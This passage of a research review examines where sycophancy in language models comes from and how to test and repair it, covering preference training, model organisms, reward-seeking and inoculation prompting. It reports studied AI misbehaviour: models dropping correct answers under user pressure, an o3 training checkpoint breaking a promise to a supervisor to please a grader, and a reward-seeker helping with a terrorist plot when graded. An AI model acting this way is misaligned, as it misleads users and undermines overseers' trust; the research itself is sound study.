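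They also tried to select the 25,000 pairs most likely to encourage yielding. Students trained on those pairs were at most three points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random ones. Any random 75,000 pairs from the Qwen teachers produced about as much sycophancy as the full dataset. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

Another problem with copying as an explanation is that the student dropped over a third of its correct answers, while the teacher whose replies it learned to prefer dropped 13.6%. The student went beyond both teachers in the direction in which they differ.

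This is hard to explain on a strict narrow-behaviour view, because nothing in the data taught the response "when a user objects, change the answer". The persona view explains it better, since perhaps 100,000 small differences in wording and helpfulness together suggest an author who happens to give way. This would resemble the inference account of emergent misalignment, with an accommodating author in place of a malicious one.

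But the researchers measured only one form of sycophancy, on factual multiple-choice questions. They did not check whether OLMo also gave more praise, validated more feelings or changed its tone. Training might only have taught it to act on the user's latest message, a useful habit when the user wants a shorter email that becomes harmful when he is wrong about a fact. A model could learn that without becoming more flattering in other ways. Because the versions of OLMo from before and after DPO are public, anyone could score them for praise and validation.

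One small result counts against the idea that sycophancy comes from a flattering persona. When the researchers told the pre-DPO model that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with users, it abandoned its answers only 0.8 points more often. When they told it that it yields to social pressure and changes disputed answers, the increase was 16 points. At least in this model, playing a sycophant on request is only loosely connected to giving way on facts.

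The rise from 12% to 32% also applies only to objections that don't name another answer. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, OLMo accepted it about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so preference training can't have caused that behaviour.

### What comes from pre-training

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced such behaviour further back. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, starting with base models, and measured the influence of a claim separately from the model's confidence in its own answer. The *gap* is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability, and the *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

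push = gap before − gap after

Suppose a base model favours the correct sales figure by 2 units, and the user's claim shifts it 3 units towards a wrong one, so the model changes its answer. After post-training, the model might favour the correct figure by 6 units, and the claim might shift it by 4. The model now keeps its answer, although the claim influences it more than before. A test that only counts changed answers would show an improvement.

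Every base model already deferred to claims placed before the question. Base models also ranked speakers much as the released models trained from them did. Across ten pairs of suggestions, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is usually wrong, the same suggestion had more influence on both the base and released model in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this is simpler than deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

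Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When a user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models available for testing mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave way more often than its base model did when the two were equally confident. Models gave way more often when the user named an alternative answer, and the post-trained models then switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

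Sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then increased it in the OLMo-2 family and reduced it in the Tülu-3 family. Blank and colleagues also found a reduction in Tülu-3, from 11% to 7%, but when they replaced the replies in its preference data with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the source of the replies.

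These results split sycophantic agreement itself into two habits with different origins, which favours the separate-habits view. But they are also compatible with a persona explanation. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches a base model to play an assistant, so if giving way appears at that stage, it may be part of the ordinary assistant character, as some of the steering and role-playing results also suggested. Yao and colleagues measured only which answer letter the model was about to choose, so they could not tell whether an apologetic or flattering manner appeared at the same time. They also mention another group's finding that some small base models abandon their answers about half the time, so the contrast between base and fine-tuned models may depend on how researchers set up a conversation with a model that hasn't been trained for it.

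### Pleasing the grader

A sycophantic assistant may have learned to work out what earns a high score, which in chat is often flattery, and may have no particular interest in the user. Marks and colleagues built this disposition into their reward-model sycophant, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of it in a model whose developers had not built it in.

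Normally a model that serves the grader behaves like one that serves its users, because graders are supposed to reward what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on fictional documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader prefers a certain Python style and users prefer the alternative. The other learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

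logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(users prefer it)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). If the copies used that style 80% and 30% of the time, the difference would be about 2.2, and the model would be siding with the grader.

They applied this to four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership more often as training progressed. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

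This makes reward-seeking a serious alternative to the persona view, since a single strategy could produce praise, agreement and validation wherever each is rewarded. But it isn't evidence that o3, let alone GPT-4o, flattered people to get reward. The tests centred on coding and agentic tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that the same model might reason about graders when it writes code and rely on habits that satisfy users when it chats. Reward-seeking also fits poorly, at least for factual agreement, with the finding that users' false beliefs still influenced models that expected only an independent grader to see their answers.

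The two explanations predict different behaviour if a model learns from documents that graders penalise compliments but users enjoy them. A reward-seeker should stop complimenting people, while a flatterer should continue. Testing this would only require adapting an existing method from Python style to conversation.

### Broad training and narrow training

Most laboratory experiments on sycophancy use one dataset with one format, so a model can do well by learning a single rule, such as choosing the answer that suits the user's biography. But a company trains its assistant on thousands of kinds of task, and a rule like that helps with few of them.

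*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

For example, suppose training rewards 1,000 replies, spread evenly across ten kinds of task. A habit specific to one kind of task can be reinforced 100 times, while a strategy that works on all of them can be reinforced 1,000 times. With 500 kinds of task, each specific habit can be reinforced only twice, but the general strategy can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

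The argument favours general dispositions over narrow habits, but it doesn't establish which disposition training will produce. A wish to please people would increase reward in many kinds of conversations that users rate, but it wouldn't help when a program checks the code. Working out what the grader rewards would help in both cases. So a flattering persona is a plausible result if most of the reward comes from user ratings, and reward-seeking becomes more likely as the share of automatically checked tasks grows. A model could also learn both and switch between them.

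A model may use even a general strategy only in some settings. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* found that its model stayed aligned when there was no clear grader. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a model of this kind normally refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Similarly, an approval-seeking assistant might flatter people only in conversations that resemble the ones users had rated, though nearly all of a chatbot's conversations could fit that description.

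There is some evidence that traits spread in broad training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training for traits such as truthfulness and humility into its regular reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. But OpenAI trained several good traits together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training any one of them would have produced the others.

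Narrow experiments may therefore underestimate how far sycophancy spreads when a company trains an assistant, unless the company's data also contain many counterexamples. In Su and colleagues' work, such counterexamples confined the sycophantic character to prompts with a trigger.

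## What should a test model copy from a sycophantic assistant?

Laboratory models get narrower training than commercial assistants, and how much this matters depends on what researchers want the models for. *Three types of model organism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts such models by purpose. Researchers build some to make a safety problem as hard as possible, so that a method that works on them should also work on a real case. They make others through small changes to a realistic training process, to show how a flaw could arise. For the third type, they put the flaw in directly, by any method that works, and study how the model behaves.

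A sycophantic model for testing detection tools must be at least as hard to catch as a real sycophant, but how it became sycophantic doesn't matter. To study causes, researchers need realistic training, because fine-tuning a model on 3,000 flattering conversations can't show why thumbs-up ratings would produce flattery. To test a repair, they need a model whose flaw works the same way as the real assistant's. Suppose the sourdough man's assistant accepts his false sales figure because it treats everything in the prompt as true. A repair that works on a test model that accepts the figure to flatter him might not work on his assistant. The rest of the test model must also work normally, or researchers can't tell what the repair damages.

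One model rarely meets all these demands. The reward-model sycophant was a good test for auditors because its aim was well hidden, but it was trained on fictional studies about chocolate in recipes, which no company uses to train an assistant. Blank and colleagues' OLMo students are useful for studying causes because they came from a realistic training stage, but they have no hidden aim for an auditor to find.

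### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Model organisms can be suspiciously easy to read from the inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 of them, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their training data included false facts, bad advice, lists of numbers and a word-guessing game. The method has three steps:

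1. Give the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, and record the activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. Average the difference, δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original), at each position.
3. Translate δ into the words the model associates with it, or add δ to the activations while the model writes.

δ usually contained clear signs of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For example, one model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". An automated investigator with these results and only five prompts identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

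Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried, and better on ordinary text in two.

A constant signal like this could be mistaken for a persona. If fine-tuning adds a flattery signal to every input, the signal will be present when the model praises, agrees and validates, but also when it converts miles to kilometres. A researcher who looked only at sycophantic replies might conclude that the signal caused them all. None of the 33 models was sycophantic, so this has not been shown to happen with sycophancy, but researchers could easily guard against it by checking for the signal on unrelated text.

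Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But one of the three models, a small Llama, also learned the false facts less well, so some of the traces may have faded because it had learned less.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by adjusting the training until different versions of a model showed the same quirk about equally often. They trained 61 small models to treat false claims about cakes as true, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount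 of unrelated data made the oracle less accurate twice, made it more accurate twice, and made little difference in the other four.

Two other changes worked better. Szablewski and colleagues reran OLMo's original preference training with examples of the quirk mixed in. These made up less than 2.5% of the data, according to their summary post, *The model organism lottery*. The resulting models were among the hardest to read with the oracle and with steering. The team also tried distillation, training a clean model from another family on a quirky model's replies. The oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on the distilled models, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained ones. If this holds for larger models, flattery that an assistant picked up from another model's replies, as OpenAI's models picked up goblins, could be very hard to identify from the assistant's activations.

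### Are model organisms too artificial?

Narrow training has drawn other complaints besides its readable traces. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) argue that it leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained, so odd habits can develop that ordinary training would have corrected. They also suspect that what a model learns this way is more fragile and transfers less well to related tasks.

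*Your model organisms might be fried*, by a team at Arcadia Alignment, reports that most of the model organisms the team tested had much less coherent preferences than the models they came from and followed instructions less well, even when they kept their scores on a standard knowledge test. Some AuditBench models based on Qwen mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 replies, although the prompts did not assign them that role. Such damage would confound a study of sycophancy, since a model might give way to users simply because its preferences are unstable.

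Some replies to that post are persuasive. An AuditBench developer pointed out that the project's main results used Llama models, and that an unusual chat format probably explained why one Qwen model had trouble reasoning before it answered. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong. In their view, the organisms are still decent assistants, but their quirks are too prominent. That would spoil them as auditing tests but matter less for studies of extreme character training.

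The main argument for using model organisms is that researchers know what is wrong with them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that with naturally occurring flaws, the truth is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control. GPT-4o is a good example. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* suggests making up for model organisms' lack of realism with variety. If several unrelated ways of building a sycophantic model all produced the same spread of traits, the result would be hard to dismiss. A participant in the discussion of *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* would accept a model organism built to test one expected phenomenon, but doubts that discoveries made by freely exploring one would generalise.

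The unconstrained behaviour is the most serious problem for deciding whether sycophancy is a persona or a habit, because it could make flattery spread further in a laboratory model than in a company's assistant. However, varied training may favour general dispositions, which would tend to make flattery spread further in the company's assistant. Cloud and Slocum suggest putting the narrow data into a broad training mix to see whether the effect persists.

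### Three ways to build a closer copy

The most faithful copy of the GPT-4o update would add a user-approval reward to a complete training mix. A researcher could take an open pipeline such as OLMo's, train one reward model on quality and another on users' votes, and combine them:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Training one copy with w at zero and others with higher values would show which traits get stronger as approval counts for more. Votes from Chatbot Arena could stand in for ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a related one, which injects bad behaviour into real post-training datasets in controlled proportions, but there the behaviour is chosen in advance rather than selected by users' approval.

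Preference training with a sycophantic teacher takes fewer resources. As in Blank and colleagues' experiments, the preferred replies would come from a more sycophantic model and the rejected replies from a less sycophantic one. But teachers differ in many ways at once. If the preferred teacher also gives more compliments, the student may start complimenting people only because it learned that difference between its teachers. The researcher would need a teacher that gives in to users on facts in plain language, and would have to check its replies for praise before using them.

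Character training starts from a written description of the assistant's personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method, which AI companies use privately. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including an overly flattering assistant that "always agrees, heaps praise, and excuses your mistakes". A large model answered prompts while following the statements, and the researchers used DPO to train a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both.

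The trained characters were hard to dislodge. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice and the trained model had to continue. A classifier recognised the intended persona in Llama's continuations with an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for a version trained without the reflections and conversations. However, Maiya and colleagues' main results average over the personas or concentrate on three others, so they are only weak evidence about the flatterer. The flatterer's description also names both agreement and praise, so finding both in the trained model would be expected. A better experiment would use a description that mentioned only praise and test whether the model also became more agreeable.

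| Way of building the copy | What it would reproduce | What it would miss | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-approval reward in a full training mix | Competing rewards, many subjects, and other data that restrains side effects | OpenAI's actual ratings and weights, the size of GPT-4o, and users' reactions over weeks | Studying causes |
| Preference training with a sycophantic teacher | A faint signal spread over many ordinary replies | Any role for users' approval | Testing detection tools, and studying how one model's habits reach another |
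| Character training from a description | A broad, stable persona | How a persona could arise by accident | Showing what a real persona shift looks like, and testing repairs on one |

### What to measure before and after training

Whichever copy researchers build, they should run the same tests on the original model, the trained model and a control trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. They should also score the training replies for every trait they test. Otherwise, a trait that was already present in the rewarded replies will look like evidence for a persona.

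| Trait | Measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the model accepts a false claim, and how often it drops a correct answer after an objection | True claims and expert corrections, which it should accept |
| Praise | Praise beyond what the user's work deserves | Good work as well as bad |
| Validation | How often it tells both people in a conflict that they are right | The same conflict described by an outsider |
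| Tone and emoji | Blind ratings of warmth; emoji and exclamation marks per 1,000 words | Replies of similar length and content |
| Unrelated traits | Accuracy when the user gives no opinion, instruction-following, and preferences among other traits | The control model |
| Contexts absent from training | All of the above in new subjects, languages and formats | The trained context |

A single score is too coarse to measure praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and most of the excessive praise they found concerned the outcome. Their earlier steering experiments tested only adjectives describing the user, so they may have missed the most common kind.

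For validation, *SyPS* (2026) offers a simple way to separate a general tendency from a reaction to pressure. It scores replies to neutral and altered versions of a prompt and takes the difference:

Δ = sycophancy when the user asks for reassurance − sycophancy with neutral wording

It does the same for emotional pressure and for an instruction to judge independently. If training raises the neutral score but leaves Δ unchanged, the model has become more validating in general. If only Δ rises, it has learned to respond to requests for reassurance.

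The framing of a conversation can greatly change how sycophantic a model appears. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on 93% of the sycophancy items when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends. The rate was 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt cast the model as an expert. A team that tested only one of these prompts would have judged the model either highly sycophantic or nearly free of sycophancy, depending on which it chose.

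Maiya and colleagues' test of preferences would help detect changes in traits nobody thought to list. They told a model to adopt one of two randomly chosen traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and had a judge guess its choice from the reply. From 25,000 replies, they ranked about 150 traits with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Training raised the ratings of the desired traits and lowered those of opposing traits that the descriptions had not mentioned, which they take as a sign that the whole persona had changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Elo ratings are relative and some traits have to fall when others rise, though which ones fall is more informative.

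Their results also show why the control matters. Qwen 2.5 7B's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% when they trained it to be loving, and almost as far, to 47.9%, when they instead trained it to be candid and tell hard truths. Without the second result, the first would look like another case of warmth damaging accuracy.

### How the three views would differ

Suppose a researcher trains an assistant only to accept false sales figures in business plans, using plain language and no compliments. The numbers below are invented and show percentage-point changes from the control. The persona column assumes the model has become a yes-man.

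| Measurement (invented results) | Narrow behaviour | Persona | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts false figures in business plans | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Accepts false claims about medicine or history | +2 | +30 | +25 |
| Praises work excessively | 0 | +18 | +1 |
| Sides with both people in a conflict | 0 | +20 | +2 |
| Sounds noticeably warmer | 0 | +12 | 0 |
| Makes errors when the user gives no opinion | +1 | +1 | +1 |

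The second row separates a narrow behaviour from the other two views, and the next three rows separate a persona from a habit of agreeing. The last row helps identify the character, because a sincere enthusiast with poor judgment would score higher there than a yes-man. With 500 prompts per measurement, chance could produce differences of about six points, so the small changes in the table would count as zero. Repeated training runs would add more variation.

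This pattern would not appear in the copy trained on user approval, because users may reward every trait in the table. For that copy, the researcher could stop one trait from affecting the reward. For example, another model could delete all compliments from each reply before the approval model scores it. In another invented result, excessive praise might still rise by 15 points if the persona view is right, but by only 1 if the separate-habits view is right. She would still have to check that compliments were no more common in the high-scoring replies than in the low-scoring ones.

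### Asking for the flaw during training

Repairs for sycophancy can also help to test the three views. One repair, *inoculation prompting*, is used during training. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model on the flawed replies, and then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Asking for flattery during training is meant to make the model less likely to learn it as its default.

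Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning Gemma 2B on greatest common divisor problems. In every training example, the user proposed a correct answer, and the model praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the solution. After this training, the model also tended to confirm wrong answers.

Adding a sentence such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts usually reduced this false agreement, both on the original kind of problem and on other tasks. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the sentence much less effective. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did little, so a fixed prompt alone was evidently not enough here, although *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work attributing part of inoculation's effect to having any fixed prompt during training.

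Wichers and colleagues also tried inoculating the model with instructions to praise the user or to gush. All of these instructions reduced praise, but most left false agreement unchanged or made it worse. They do not discuss the reverse effect, whether the instructions about correctness also reduced praise.

The result favours separate habits, but the persona view could also explain it. An instruction to praise the user accounts for the compliments in the training data but not the constant confirmation, so the data would still suggest an assistant that confirms whatever it hears. A better test would be to train on praise alone and check whether the model also starts agreeing with false claims, and whether an instruction to praise prevents this.

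Wichers and colleagues also offer a rough theory of when inoculation affects a second trait. Let T be the strength of a trait. The change in T when people later use the model without the instruction is about

k × (T in the training replies − T in the original model with the instruction)

where k measures how well the training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliments score 10 in the original model and 80 in the training replies. Ordinary training would raise the score by 70. If an instruction to gush already brings the original model to 75, and k is 1, inoculated training raises it by only 5. In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

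By this reasoning, inoculating against one trait also blocks any other trait that the instruction brings out. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped it from learning empathy. When the replies were playful and brief, asking for brevity left the playfulness almost intact. A developer who inoculates against gushing might therefore lose some wanted warmth. A quick preliminary test of the persona view would be to tell an ordinary assistant to praise people and check whether it also accepts more false claims. If it does, the theory predicts that an instruction to praise should inoculate against both.

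### How lasting and how broad are the repairs?

Inoculation may hide a trait without removing it. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code while telling them they were malicious. The models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and "You write secure code" brought back some of it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the prompt used in training. Prompts were more likely to bring the misalignment back if they produced activations similar to those from the training prompts, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did.

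These experiments measured misalignment, but the problem could be worse for sycophancy. Users seldom tell an assistant that it is evil, but they often insist that they are right when they are wrong. That is close to the instruction that worked best for Wichers and colleagues. When Wichers and colleagues told their trained models to behave as if the user's solution were correct, the inoculated models were about as sycophantic as the others. The models may simply have been following the instruction, but the result leaves open how an inoculated assistant would respond if the sourdough man wrote, "My sales figure is correct."

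Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this kind of leakage by adding clean examples without the inoculation instruction. On average across six set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under other prompts and the model kept more of the intended trait, though not every set-up improved. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe the use of inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and other researchers have found that it protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation against sycophancy only with supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well it would have worked on the reward that OpenAI blames for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

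Shapira and colleagues tried removing weights, but this repair also failed to carry over reliably from factual agreement to praise and validation. They also tested system prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user and, in the open models, steering. Both made the models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. The more a repair reduced deference to users, the more it tended to reduce this useful updating, with a correlation of 0.87 in commercial models and 0.90 in open ones. A developer who tested such a repair only on users' mistakes would record a success, even if the assistant now also rejected the correct sales figure that the sourdough man pasted in from an industry report.
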